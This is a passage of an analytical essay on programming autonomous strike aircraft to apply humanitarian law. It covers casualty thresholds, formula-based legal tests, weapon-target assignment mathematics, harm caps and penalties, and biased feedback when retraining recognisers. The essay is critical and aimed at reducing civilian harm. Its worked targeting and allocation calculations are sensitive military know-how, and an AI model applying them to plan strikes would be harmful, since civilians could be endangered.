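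Schmitt and Thurnher outlined the same idea a decade earlier. They thought that accepting one civilian casualty to destroy one tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting, and that a commander who considered even one too many should not use the weapon. A fixed limit has to be low because it applies equally to a tank far from the front and one firing on friendly troops. They would therefore let later systems raise the limit for a tank in a large group or one heading for the front.

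Some lawyers reject the idea of calculating whether a strike's benefit justifies the risk to civilians. Wagner, whom Zając quotes, holds that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar station at a particular moment is worth. Zając answers that artillery shells and torpedoes also take time to arrive, so anyone who fires them has to value the target beforehand. Doswald-Beck says nobody can state that a factory is worth some number of civilians. Zając agrees that nobody could defend an exact figure such as 241, but he thinks reasonable people would agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank is nearly always excessive, and that killing one usually is not.

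That leaves a wide range in between, which a price tag does not have to settle. A price of 2 can mean that two deaths would clearly not be excessive, without implying that a third would be. Zając believes that his proposals would satisfy a strict ethical rule from the philosopher Adil Haque, under which soldiers should hold back from any attack that is not clearly proportionate. It seems to me reasonable to demand this caution of a commander, but not to demand that a price mark exactly where deaths become excessive.

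A commander can set a limit on civilian harm that is low enough far more easily than she can find the exact point at which harm becomes excessive. But a strike within that limit must still meet the duty to keep harm as low as feasible. If the limit is two civilian deaths and the aircraft could destroy the tank without killing any civilians by waiting ten minutes, a strike that kills one would breach that duty.

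Valuing targets in civilian lives becomes dangerous if programmers let a high value offset doubt about what the target is. Suppose staff value a missile launcher at 10 civilian lives, and the software flags a vehicle on a road where only 19% of its flags are correct. The expected benefit of the strike is 0.19 × 10, or 1.9 lives. If a wrongly flagged vehicle carries one civilian driver, who dies, the expected harm is 0.81 lives. The strike passes easily, although about four in five such strikes would hit a civilian vehicle. The weapon therefore needs a separate test of the target's identity that military value cannot override.

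### A veto on forbidden actions

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. The name comes from the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. One part of the software proposes an attack, and the governor checks it against two lists before the weapon can fire. The first list contains prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and the second contains obligations, which are orders that call for an attack. The weapon may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does.

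A veto works well for rules with a clear yes or no, such as a ban on attacks outside the square or after the two hours are up. Proportionality is harder because it requires comparing two quantities, harm and advantage. Arkin proposed a table with five levels for one and four for the other. Zając thinks this table has the same problem as a simpler one by the lawyer J. D. Wright, which rates both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. Wright treats a strike with moderate harm and moderate advantage as proportionate, but advises against it in a counterinsurgency. Staff who use his table have to argue about what counts as "moderate" instead of what counts as "excessive".

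### The legal tests as formulas

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, go further and write out the tests as formulas. Each option in their model is a combination of a target, a weapon and a way of delivering it. The software lists the possible results of each option, gives each result a probability, and scores it on military advantage and on the well-being of civilians. It then averages the scores:

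expected score = sum of P(result) × score(result)

Below, MA and Civ stand for an option's expected scores on military advantage and civilian well-being. Zurek and colleagues make Civ inversely proportional to harm, so on the simplest scale Civ = 1/harm. The scores can come from a formula or from machine learning trained on human ratings, but Zurek and colleagues argue that the tests should be explicit rules, so that investigators can later see why an option passed. They criticise Arkin's design for having no link to software that learns from data. Their article contains no worked scenario, so the numbers here are invented.

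**Lawful target.** A filter removes every option aimed at people or objects that the law protects from attack. The model assumes this filter works, which is a large assumption because recognition software can perform badly in new terrain.

**Least harm among equal targets.** An option fails if another option has

MA(other) = MA(option) and Civ(other) > Civ(option)

This test is based on Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, which covers targets that offer a "similar" advantage. The formula instead requires exactly the same advantage, and two averages calculated from many probabilities will almost never be identical. If one strike has an advantage of 8.00 and another 7.99, the test does not compare their harm. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, uses "approximately equal",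 which is closer to the treaty, although someone would then have to decide how large a difference to allow. The test is also redundant in the 2023 version, because if two options have the same positive advantage, the more harmful one always fails the minimisation test as well.

**Proportionality.** As printed, an option passes if

MA ≤ p × Civ

where p is a number that separates excessive harm from acceptable harm. The inequality is the wrong way round. Take a strike with a harm of 1, so that Civ is also 1, and set p at 5. The strike passes if its advantage is 4 and fails if its advantage is 8, so it becomes unlawful by achieving more. Reading Civ as harm does not help, because the formula would then require a minimum amount of harm for each unit of advantage.

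This looks like a slip and not a considered rule. Kwik and colleagues have the test the right way round, as harm/MA ≤ p. With Civ = 1/harm, that becomes

MA × Civ ≥ 1/p

The 2023 article also cites its own formulas by numbers that are three too high, so editing probably introduced some of the errors. But a programmer who copied the printed inequality would still build a weapon that favors pointless strikes.

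**Harm minimisation.** An option passes only if no other option has a higher MA × Civ, so it must have the lowest harm per unit of advantage.

**Commander's goals.** Every score must reach the minimum the commander set for it. She can set one for Civ as well as MA, so this test can also include a casualty cut-off.

**Treaty limits.** An option fails if any of its features, such as the type of ammunition, is on a list of forbidden ones. Such a list cannot cover weapons that are lawful only in some places. For example, a 1980 protocol bans dropping incendiary weapons from the air on targets within a concentration of civilians, but does not ban these weapons everywhere. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge such conditional rules and leave the details for later work.

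An option has to pass every test, and the software ranks those that do by military advantage. The ranking matters only when several options tie for the best ratio, because the minimisation test rejects all the others.

### Two options and no answer

Suppose the aircraft have found a supply lorry in an open field and a tank near a farmhouse. Striking the lorry (option A) has an advantage of 2 and an expected harm of 0.1. Striking the tank (option B) has an advantage of 8 and an expected harm of 1. The commander requires an advantage of at least 5. The table uses the corrected formula for the proportionality test, with p = 0.2.

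| Test | A: lorry | B: tank |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful target | passes | passes |
| Least harm among equal targets | passes | passes |
| Proportionality (harm/MA at most 0.2) | passes, 0.05 | passes, 0.125 |
| Harm minimisation (highest MA × Civ) | passes, 20 | fails, 8 |
| Commander's goal (MA at least 5) | fails | passes |
| Treaty limits | passes | passes |

Neither option passes. B fails only because A has a better ratio, and the commander has already ruled A out as not worth doing. Zurek and colleagues state that if no option is left, no attack can both meet the commander's goals and comply with the law, but that does not follow here.

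The availability of A is not a legal reason to reject B. Article 57(3) applies when two targets offer a similar advantage, and advantages of 2 and 8 are not similar. The duty to minimise harm concerns the choice of weapons and methods, so the relevant question is whether the aircraft could attack the tank in a less harmful way. Even then, Kwik and colleagues note, commanders may reject a precaution that would sacrifice too much military advantage. Whether B is lawful depends on whether one expected death is excessive for that tank. B passes this test with p set at 0.2, but that value is invented.

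An obvious repair is to apply the commander's goal first and then minimise harm among the options that remain. B would then pass, but the result would depend heavily on where the goal is set. If a third option had an advantage of 4.9 and a harm of 0.1, a goal of 5 would exclude it, and the aircraft would cause ten times the harm for slightly more advantage. A commander could even set her goal to exclude less harmful options.

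Minimising the ratio of harm to advantage also does not always minimise harm. A fourth option with an advantage of 20 and a harm of 2 would have a ratio of 0.1, so it would beat B's 0.125 while killing twice as many people. If B already achieves what the commander needs, it is hard to see how choosing the deadlier strike could count as a precaution. A better rule would select the least harmful option that meets a justified goal, and refer the choice to a person when giving up a little advantage would save lives.

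Zurek and colleagues think the key difficulty is scoring advantage and harm, not balancing them. Scoring is hard, but this example goes wrong even with perfect scores.

### What an average hides

Strikes with the same expected harm can differ greatly in how many people they could kill. A limit of one expected death allows a strike that is certain to kill one person, but also one with a 1% chance of killing 100 people in a shelter.

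The model can make such a strike look even safer, because it drops results whose probability is below a set threshold. With a threshold of 2%, it leaves out the deaths of the 100 people, and the expected harm falls to zero. The threshold is meant to exclude results with no reasonable chance of happening, but it should also depend on how bad the result would be.

Averaging Civ instead of harm also distorts the result. Suppose a strike is equally likely to kill one person or nine, so the expected harm is 5 deaths. On the simple scale, Civ is 1 in the first case and 1/9 in the second. The average is about 0.56, the same score as a strike certain to kill 1.8 people. The good outcome raises the average much more than the bad one lowers it, so a gamble with civilian lives would score higher than a strike with the same expected harm but a certain outcome. Averaging the harm first and then inverting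 it would avoid this.

Engineers could add a second limit, such as a maximum chance of killing ten or more people. They would still have to choose that maximum, and they cannot tell from the word "expected" in the treaty how much weight to give an unlikely disaster.

### Many strikes, each acceptable

Suppose an army launches hundreds of these aircraft and they carry out 200 strikes, each with an expected harm of 0.5 civilian deaths. Every strike is well within a limit of 1, but together they kill about 100 civilians. The risk of a rare disaster also grows with the number of strikes. If 100 strikes each carry an independent 1% chance of mass deaths, the chance of at least one such disaster is 63%.

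A high death toll does not by itself make a series of strikes disproportionate. But strikes that are each proportionate may be disproportionate together, because deaths add up across strikes and military advantage often does not. If both added up, the ratio of harm to advantage for the whole series could not be worse than the worst single ratio. Suppose the first 100 of 200 strikes have already broken the enemy force. The next 100 gain very little, and the 50 deaths they cause may be excessive, even though the software assigns a tank the same value as it did that morning. Schmitt and Thurnher make a similar point about a command post, which is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat.

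According to the ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I, which Zając quotes, a concerted attack in many places "can only be judged in its entirety". This can favour the attacker, since a strike that gains little by itself may be essential to the whole. It also means that checking each strike separately can't establish that a large operation is legal. Someone has to keep a running total of the harm and judge whether the remaining targets are still worth the harm of attacking them. A commander could limit the harm from the whole mission as well as from each strike, and the aircraft would then have to divide the permitted harm among themselves, as they do their weapons.

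### Whether "excessive" can be a number

Dorsey objects to any numerical casualty cut-off, however well chosen. She argues that proportionality can't be settled in advance with "absolute arithmetic values", because it depends on judging each attack in its own circumstances. Drawing on conversations with senior military lawyers, she adds that these decisions are meant to be difficult. A cut-off makes them easier, and in her view it encourages commanders to see civilians as data points and to approve any attack below the limit without proper scrutiny. She presents these as risks and does not measure how often they occur.

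Winter argues the opposite in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*. He regards proportionality as a utilitarian rule because it weighs gain against harm, much as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham weighed pleasure against pain. In his view, states could therefore list the gains and harms that count, give them weights, and have programmers turn the result into an algorithm. The machine would only apply judgements that people had already made.

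Winter concedes that there is dispute over which harms and gains to count. For example, it is unclear whether psychological injury counts as a harm, or whether political pressure counts as a gain. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted an attack on a power station partly because Ethiopia meant it to push Eritrea towards a ceasefire. Winter starts by including every gain and every harm, which would make the calculation more complete but would not provide a common unit for comparing them.

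His version of the rule also differs from the treaty's. It forbids any harm greater than the gain, whereas the treaty forbids harm that is excessive in relation to the gain. Lawyers whom Zając quotes take this to mean that close cases are not violations. Bentham's method needs an exact point of balance, which the law does not seem to require.

Commanders already use thresholds, as defenders of numbers often reply, but these determine who must approve a strike, not whether it is lawful. Zurek and colleagues give a better reply, in which they imagine an attack on a hotel where the enemy's high command is meeting. The commander who approves it could not say how much weight she gave to each additional adjutant killed or waiter injured. The law does not require her to, as long as a reasonable commander could have struck the same balance. Schmitt and Thurnher likewise argue that a preset threshold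 has to be reasonable, not exact.

Dorsey is right that no number can define "excessive", but a commander can set a numerical limit well below what would be excessive for a known type of target in a known place over a few hours. Her worry about rubber-stamping is more serious for an autonomous weapon than for the staffs she writes about. An officer can refuse a strike that is under the limit because something about it seems wrong, but the weapon will carry it out unless someone has programmed that particular reason to refuse. A separate moral objection is that no one should assign a value to lives at all.

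### The safety of one's own troops

Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly soldiers protects them, and Schmitt and Thurnher count this as ordinary military advantage. Some commentators also count protecting the attackers during the attack itself, for instance by bombing from a safer distance. Schmitt and Thurnher disagree, and describe their own position as the more generally accepted one. They treat the attackers' safety as part of precautions, where it bears on whether a less harmful method of attack is feasible. They also warn that counting it as advantage could lead to more use of autonomous weapons, which are very good at keeping their own side out of danger.

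Whether the programmers count the risk to the aircraft can decide which strike the software permits. Suppose an aircraft can attack the tank from close range, with a 30% chance of being shot down and an expected harm to civilians of 0.2, or from far away, with a 5% chance of being shot down and an expected harm of 0.8. If only the tank counts, both attacks have an advantage of 8, and the software chooses the close one because it is less harmful. This is a rare case in which the test for equal targets would work as printed. If the programmers instead deduct 12 points for a lost aircraft, the close attack has an advantage of 8 − 0.3 × 12 = 4.4, which falls short of the commander's goal of 5. The distant attack scores 8 − 0.05 × 12 = 7.4 and passes, even though its expected harm to civilians is four times as high.

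The philosopher Thomas Hurka would trade soldiers' lives against the lives of enemy civilians at roughly one to one. Zając applies this to the American captain who fired on a house with a mother and child inside to save two wounded men. If there had been two mothers with two children each, the captain would have had to find another way or accept that his men would die. Hurka's rule doesn't allow the same trade for an unmanned aircraft, because nobody is on board. Zając sees this as an opportunity, because an army can order a machine to fire second or sacrifice itself when it could not ask the same of a crew. A commander with six aircraft and no replacements may be less willing to give that order, because an aircraft lost at noon cannot stop the tanks that reach her soldiers in the evening.

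## Sharing weapons among targets and revising after each round

There are still too few weapons for all the strikes that pass the permission tests. Since the 1950s, operations researchers have studied how to divide weapons among targets, which they call the weapon-target assignment problem. Their standard formula counts the value of the targets, and sometimes the cost of the weapons, but not harm to civilians. Anyone who adds civilian harm to the formula also sets, knowingly or not, how much of it to accept in exchange for destroying a tank.

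### The assignment problem

Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives the usual version. The planner chooses how many weapons to send at each target so as to

minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here Vᵢ is the value of target i, pᵢⱼ is the probability that one weapon of type j kills it, and xᵢⱼ is the number of those weapons sent at it. The product is the chance that the target survives them all, so the sum is the expected value of the surviving targets. Each xᵢⱼ must be a whole number, and the planner cannot send more weapons of any type than she has. The formula assumes that shots succeed or fail independently, so two weapons with a kill probability of 0.5 leave the target a 25% chance of surviving.

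Suppose a tank is worth 12 points, a lorry is worth 1, and each of four identical weapons has a 0.5 probability of killing either target. The first weapon sent at the tank removes 6 points of expected surviving value, the second removes 3, the third 1.5, and the fourth 0.75. The first weapon sent at the lorry would remove only 0.5, so all four go to the tank. When the weapons are identical, sending each one where it removes the most expected value always gives the best assignment.

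The same method can perform badly when the weapons differ. Suppose tanks A and B are worth 10 points each. A long-range weapon has a kill probability of 0.9 against A and 0.8 against B, while a short-range weapon has 0.8 against A and cannot reach B. The method first sends the long-range weapon at A, because that is the largest single gain, at 9 points. The short-range weapon can then add only 0.8, for a total of 9.8. Sending the long-range weapon at B and the short-range weapon at A gains 16.

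To be certain of the best answer, software may therefore have to compare whole assignments. With 20 weapons and 12 targets, there are about 4 × 10²¹ of them. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) credits Lloyd and Witsenhausen with the proof that the problem is at least weakly NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to find the exact optimum quickly in every large case. But good approximations exist. Norkin uses logarithms to turn the product into a sum, then replaces the resulting curve with short straight lines, which lets standard software solve the problem as accurately as the user wants.

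With six aircraft and three vehicles, there are only 4,096 possible assignments, counting the option of holding a weapon back, so any computer can check them all. For a mission of this size, the hard part is choosing the values and estimating the probabilities that go into the formula.

### Deciding again after each round

The formula assumes that all weapons are fired at once, whereas the six aircraft attack, look at the results and decide again. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process, which has four parts. The state records which vehicles still stand and how many weapons and how much time remain. An action assigns a number of weapons, possibly zero, to each vehicle. A transition rule gives the probability of each state that could follow, and an objective defines what the software is meant to achieve over the whole mission. "Markov" means that the next state depends only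 on the present state and the action, not on what happened earlier.

The software can solve such a problem backwards from the end of the mission, using

best(s) = max over a of [gain(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × best(s′)]

where s is the present state, a is an action and s′ is a possible next state. With one weapon left, the choice is easy. Once the software knows what one weapon is worth in every situation, it can work out whether to use two now or save one, and so on back to launch. The result is a rule for every situation that could arise, not a fixed list of strikes. The aircraft may change targets many times under this rule, but these are all state updates, because the kill probabilities stay as they were at launch.

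### What a look is worth

Suppose the commander has four weapons, each with a kill probability of 0.5, and wants to destroy two targets. If she fires two at each target at the same time, she has a 75% chance of destroying each target and a 56% chance (0.75 × 0.75) of destroying both.

She could instead fire one weapon at each target, look, and use the other two on whatever is left. A quarter of the time, the first round destroys both targets and she keeps two weapons. Half of the time, one target still stands, and two more weapons destroy it with probability 0.75. In the remaining quarter, both still stand, and one weapon at each destroys both with probability 0.25. Her chance of destroying both is

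0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.69

She also uses only 3.5 weapons on average. If each explosion killed an average of 0.3 civilians, the expected number of civilian deaths would fall from 1.2 to 1.05. Checking the results after every shot would lower the average to 3.25 weapons but would not raise the 69%.

Checking what each weapon hit before firing the next takes time, during which a tank may drive out of reach or a bus may arrive. But before firing a second weapon, the commander can also find out if the first hit a tractor instead of a tank.

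All of this assumes that the look gives the right answer. Suppose that a target which survives the first round has a probability e of being wrongly reported destroyed, and that the software never fires at it again. The chance of destroying both targets is then

0.25 + 0.375(1 − e) + 0.0625(1 − e)²

At an error rate of 20%, this is 59%. Above about 26%, the commander would do better to fire everything at once.

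The loss occurs because the software treats every report as correct. At a 20% error rate, a target reported destroyed has a 1 in 6 chance of still standing. If both targets are reported destroyed and two weapons remain, the software could still send one at each. The table compares the chance of destroying both targets under the two policies.

| Survivors wrongly reported destroyed | Software trusts the reports | Software also fires leftover weapons when both targets are reported destroyed |
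|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69% | 69% |
| 10% | 64% | 66% |
| 20% | 59% | 64% |
| 30% | 54% | 62% |
| 40% | 50% | 61% |

Firing the leftover weapons never does worse than the 56% from firing everything at once, however bad the reports are. But it means attacking vehicles that are probably already wrecks. Each extra explosion gains less than the earlier ones but is just as dangerous to bystanders. The people near a wreck may be crew too badly hurt to fight, whom the law protects, or people who came to help them.

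The opposite mistake, reporting a wreck as a working tank, has little effect on the chance of success. If the software makes this mistake 20% of the time and no others, the commander still destroys both targets 66% of the time, using 3.7 weapons on average. Even if it reported every wreck as a working tank, her chance would only fall to 56%. An engineer who cared only about destroying targets would program the software to report a tank as working when in doubt, which would send more explosives into wrecks beside the civilian road.

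### Defending against incoming threats

*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this process for a defender facing incoming missiles or drones. In each round, the defender fires a fixed number of interceptors and learns which threats remain only when the round ends. Some threats are harder to hit than others. The paper covers three objectives: clearing every threat in the fewest rounds on average, having the best chance of clearing them all by a deadline, and wasting as few interceptors as possible on threats already destroyed.

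The simplest rule is to spread the interceptors as evenly as possible over the remaining threats. Chen and colleagues prove that this is optimal for all three objectives if the threats are equally hard to hit, or if the defender fires at most two interceptors per round. The example of two targets and four weapons meets both conditions, so no other way of using two weapons per round would do better than 69%.

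Spreading interceptors evenly can be wrong when the threats differ. In one example, the defender has three interceptors per round and three rounds to stop threats with kill probabilities of 10%, 20% and 90%. For either deadline objective, the defender does best to open by sending two interceptors at the hardest threat, one at the next and none at the easiest, which can be left for a later round. But always favouring the hardest threat is wrong too. With three interceptors per round, two rounds, one threat at 20% and three at 60%, the defender does best to open by sending one interceptor at each of the 60% threats and none at the hardest.

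Calculating the exact optimum soon becomes impractical as threats are added, because each one doubles the number of states, and 30 threats give more than a billion. Chen and colleagues therefore tested quick rules that choose the best allocation for the current round and ignore later ones. They compared these with the exact optimum for two to seven threats. The even spread was on average no more than 15% worse than the optimum on any objective, and the quick rule designed for each objective was generally within 1%. Simulations with 10 to 30 threats gave broadly similar results, but without an exact optimum for comparison. For the deadline objective, however, Chen and colleagues also constructed examples with only two rounds in which the quick rule's chance of success is a tiny fraction of the optimum's.

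For a defender who does not know the kill probabilities, the even spread looks like a sensible choice. The results apply poorly to the six aircraft, however. In the model, the defender must fire every available interceptor in each round while any threat remains. That suits a ship's crew trying to stop every incoming missile, but a commander attacking near a road often has good reason to fire nothing until a bus has passed. The model also assumes that the reports after each round are always correct, so it does not test how errors in them make a look less valuable.

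### Learned and language-model allocators

Speed is a common argument for having software learn to allocate weapons. Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike*, trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. They compared it with a conventional optimiser in 30,000 simulated strikes, each with 10 to 20 weapons and 4 to 12 targets. The median value destroyed was 92% of the optimiser's with the network and 62% with a simple rule of thumb. The network took about 1.5 milliseconds per assignment and the optimiser about two seconds.

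These figures are for a single assignment at the start of the strike. When Gaudet and colleagues let the software reassign weapons during the strike, both the network and the optimiser did slightly worse. They attribute this to their rough estimate of which targets a weapon could still reach, and add that the simulated engagements, at 8 to 16 seconds, may be too short for reassignment to help much. Evidently, new information can make an allocation worse if the software misjudges which targets its weapons can still reach. The network could not learn restraint from this training, because the reward counted only the value of the targets destroyed and every object it could choose was a target.

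*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to assign interceptors to targets. In the simulation, ten interceptors defended three sites against ten incoming targets that did not manoeuvre. At regular intervals, the model received distances, speeds, threat levels and the previous assignment, and returned a new assignment one to two seconds later. A separate program checked the format and could switch to a conventional method after repeated errors. The interceptors stopped all ten targets, and the conventional methods performed about as well.

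This is weak evidence that the model can reason about allocation. In the published procedure, a conventional algorithm supplies the starting assignment, and the prompt instructs the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better. The model kept the same assignment throughout the run, so it may have done little more than leave a good answer unchanged. The prompt also instructs the model to prefer short distances and put important sites first. Autenrieb and Ostermann emphasise that nobody had to set numerical weights for distance, urgency and priority, but the trade-offs remain and are harder to inspect without numbers.

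*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that assigns weapons to targets without a central computer. Each aircraft knows only its own weapons and the targets it can observe. It calculates how much its weapon would add to the present assignment, bids accordingly, and exchanges messages with its neighbours until they agree. In simulations, this gave better assignments with less communication than two earlier methods. Mammadov and colleagues also write that advanced assignment algorithms minimise collateral damage by making operations more precise. However, their own objective includes only the value of surviving targets and the cost of the weapons used, so any reduction in collateral damage would be incidental.

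All of these allocators ran only in simulation, and none included a measure of civilian harm.

### Harm as a cap or a penalty

Norkin includes the cost of weapons in two ways, as a cap on total spending and as a penalty added to the value of the surviving targets. Civilian harm can take the place of cost in both. If hᵢⱼ is the number of civilian deaths expected from one weapon of type j at target i, the total expected harm is

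H = Σ hᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

With a cap, the software minimises the surviving value while keeping H at or below a limit B. With a penalty, it minimises the surviving value plus λH, where λ is the number of points added for each expected death. H is only a rough total because two weapons at the same place cannot kill the same person twice.

Suppose one tank beside the road is worth 12 points and another in an empty field is worth 4. The commander has four weapons, each with a kill probability of 0.5. Each weapon fired at the tank beside the road causes 0.4 expected deaths, and each weapon fired at the tank in the field causes none.

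| Weapons at road tank | Weapons at field tank | Expected value destroyed | Expected deaths | Extra value per extra death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.75 | 0 | |
| 1 | 3 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 0.8 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 12.5 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Software that ignores harm sends three weapons at the road tank, because this destroys the most value. With a cap of one expected death for the mission, it sends two. The second weapon adds 2.5 points and 0.4 expected deaths, while a third would add only half a point for another 0.4 deaths. A penalty between 1.25 and 6.25 points per death would produce the same plan. Since the road tank is worth 12 points, the cap implies that destroying it is worth between about two and ten civilian lives, a range the commander who set the cap may never have considered.

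A cap also leads the software to trade expected deaths for points at different rates in different places. On a busier road, where each weapon carries 0.6 expected deaths, the same cap allows only one weapon at the road tank. It rules out a second, which would have gained 4.2 points per expected death. On a quieter road, at 0.3 expected deaths per weapon, the cap allows three, and the third gains only 1.7 points per expected death. That is less than half the rate of the weapon ruled out on the busier road, but the software can still use it because the total stays under the cap.

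A penalty applies the same rate everywhere and makes the software avoid harm that gains little. But it doesn't cap the expected deaths, which keep rising as the aircraft find more valuable targets. Its effect also depends on the scale used for military value. If staff double the value of every tank because the battle is going badly and leave λ alone, they double the number of civilian deaths the software will accept to destroy a tank. A system could use both a penalty and a cap, but someone would still have to choose both numbers.

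Refusing every strike that might kill a civilian also implies a rate, since in this example it gives up 14.4 points for each expected death avoided. A commander who looks at each strike can decide well without a rate in mind, but software that repeats her rule across a whole mission applies the rates the rule implies, whether or not she has seen them.

One way to show her is to vary the cap and solve the problem again each time, as Norkin suggests for weapon costs. She can then choose from a set of plans like the rows of the table. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) similarly treats surviving targets and weapons used as separate objectives, but notes that weapon assignment typically needs an answer within seconds. That leaves little time to compare plans during an attack. Staff could instead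 run the software on realistic scenes before launch and show the commander which deaths its plans would allow and what they would achieve in return.

Sharing a mission-wide cap on expected deaths among separate aircraft is also difficult. If the cap is 1.2 and each of the six aircraft gets an equal share of 0.2, none can make a strike expected to cause 0.4 deaths, even if the others never fire. If each may use the full 1.2 without hearing from the others, the total could reach 7.2. The aircraft must communicate to keep a common count, but Mammadov and colleagues designed their method to minimize messages because radio signals can reveal an aircraft's position.

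### How the objective changes who is attacked

The choice of objective can change who is in danger even if the vehicles, weapons and probabilities stay the same. In the example of a tank worth 12 points and a lorry worth 1, software that minimises surviving value sends all four weapons at the tank. Norkin also describes an objective that maximises the chance of hitting every target. Software with that objective sends two weapons at each vehicle, because missing either one counts equally as failure. The lorry driver, who would not have been targeted under the first objective, then has a 75% chance of being hit.

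Planners can also require near-certainty of destroying a particular target. If each weapon has a 0.5 probability of destroying a tank, a 75% chance of destroying it takes two weapons and a 95% chance takes five. At 0.4 expected civilian deaths per weapon, expected deaths rise from 0.8 to two. An order to "make sure" of a tank beside the road can therefore more than double the expected civilian deaths, even though the values assigned to the tank and to a life haven't changed.

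*Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) compares maximising total enemy losses with maximising the number of battlefields on which no enemy unit survives. Under the second objective, destroying nine of the ten vehicles on a battlefield counts for nothing until the tenth is destroyed. A system with this objective could keep attacking the last vehicle in a broken group, even if its crew was retreating or trying to surrender, while a larger group elsewhere went on fighting. If the system maximised total losses instead, that last vehicle would count the same as any other.

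## Learning from the results of attacks

Software that allocates weapons takes its kill probabilities and recognition scores as given. Once the six aircraft begin to attack, they collect evidence about whether those numbers were right, and an army that ignored this evidence would repeat its mistakes. But the evidence is biased, and software that learns from it can get worse while its recorded accuracy goes up.

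### What an update can change

The mildest model update corrects an estimate of a weapon's effect, such as its kill probability. Afterward, the aircraft may send more weapons at each tank, but the aircraft still attack the same kinds of object.

Updating the recognition software has a larger effect, because it changes which objects the aircraft treat as tanks. Retraining a neural network changes a very large number of internal settings at once, so an update meant to catch one new type of tank can also change the score it gives a tractor.

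A system could also revise its decision rules, such as when to hold a weapon back or fire a second one at the same vehicle. If it did this by itself, it might learn that it destroys more tanks by waiting until they slow down at a junction. Attacks there could also kill passengers on buses that stop at the junction.

The most far-reaching updates change the thresholds for how probable it must be that a vehicle is a tank and how much civilian harm a strike may cause. The commander sets these thresholds using her own judgement. If the software raises the limit from one expected civilian death to two because too many strikes fail the check, the aircraft will carry out strikes she had ruled out.

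People can make any of these changes between missions. They collect the footage, label what it shows, retrain the software, test it on vehicles whose identity they know, and install the same new version on all six aircraft. With in-service learning, the aircraft update their own software. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua, 2020) describes the purest form, reinforcement learning where the system operates, so that training and use are no longer separate phases.

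In an intermediate arrangement, a computer on the ground retrains the software every night and sends out the new version without anyone checking it. The aircraft are then in effect learning in service, even though the computing happens elsewhere. If each aircraft learns separately, the six soon stop being identical weapons, since one may have met mostly decoys and another mostly lorries.

### Revising a kill probability

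Suppose the software starts with a kill probability of 0.8 and gives this figure the weight of ten trials, as if it had already seen eight hits and two misses. Over several missions the aircraft fire ten weapons at tanks and destroy four. The new estimate pools the two records:

(8 + 4) / (10 + 10) = 0.6

This response is sensible because, if the true hit probability were 0.8, four or fewer hits in ten would happen less than 1% of the time.

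Now suppose that half of the six misses go unseen, perhaps because of smoke or because no aircraft was left to look. If the software simply drops the shots with no result, it has four hits and three misses to learn from:

(8 + 4) / (10 + 7) = 0.71

The difference affects how many weapons the software sends when it has orders to destroy a tank with 95% certainty.

| Results the software has | Estimated kill probability | Weapons sent per tank |
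|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.8 | 2 |
| 4 hits and 3 of the 6 misses | 0.71 | 3 |
| 4 hits and all 6 misses | 0.6 | 4 |

Firing more shots does not correct the error. If the weapon hits 40% of the time and half the misses still go unseen, the record gains four hits for every three misses, and the estimated hit rate settles at about 57%. To correct the estimate, someone has to check a sample of the shots with no recorded result and find out how many missed.

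An engineer also has to choose how much weight to give the starting figure. If it counts as much as 100 trials, the same ten shots would lower the estimate only to 0.76, but if it counts as much as one trial, they would lower it to 0.44. A low weight is useful when the enemy has just fitted new armour, but it also lets a short run of bad luck change how the aircraft fight. The ten results also can't show why six shots failed. If all six came at long range, the engineer should correct only the figure for long range.

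### Mistakes recorded as successes

Misidentified targets are harder to notice than misses, because a destroyed tractor looks like a successful strike. Suppose the aircraft carry out 100 strikes and 20 of them hit civilian vehicles. If investigators discover five of these mistakes, the recorded accuracy is 95%, although the real accuracy is 80%.

When engineers retrain the recogniser on that record, they pass the errors on to it, because the 15 undiscovered mistakes are labelled as pictures of military vehicles. If all 20 vehicles were the same sort of tractor, the training data would contain 15 pictures of it labelled military and five labelled civilian. A recogniser that fitted the data perfectly would then give the next such tractor a 75% chance of being military. If that is enough for the aircraft to attack, most of the new mistakes will also be recorded as successes.

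The same can happen with people. If the software misidentifies a man as a fighter and a strike kills him, he will probably remain recorded as a fighter unless his family or a reporter can show otherwise. In Iraq, reporters on the ground found civilian deaths in a far larger share of strikes than the coalition acknowledged, so the assumption that a quarter of mistakes are discovered may be optimistic.

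An audit of randomly chosen strikes would expose the problem. If investigators thoroughly examined 20 of the 100 strikes, they would find about four wrong ones, while the ordinary record would list about one for the same 20. But they would need to reach the sites, and many may be in enemy hands.

### What the aircraft never find out

The aircraft get no feedback on vehicles they don't attack. If they pass over 50 vehicles that scored 0.6 because the threshold is 0.9, 30 of those might have been tanks, or only five. The record of strikes can't show which, so it can't be used to tell whether the threshold is too high.

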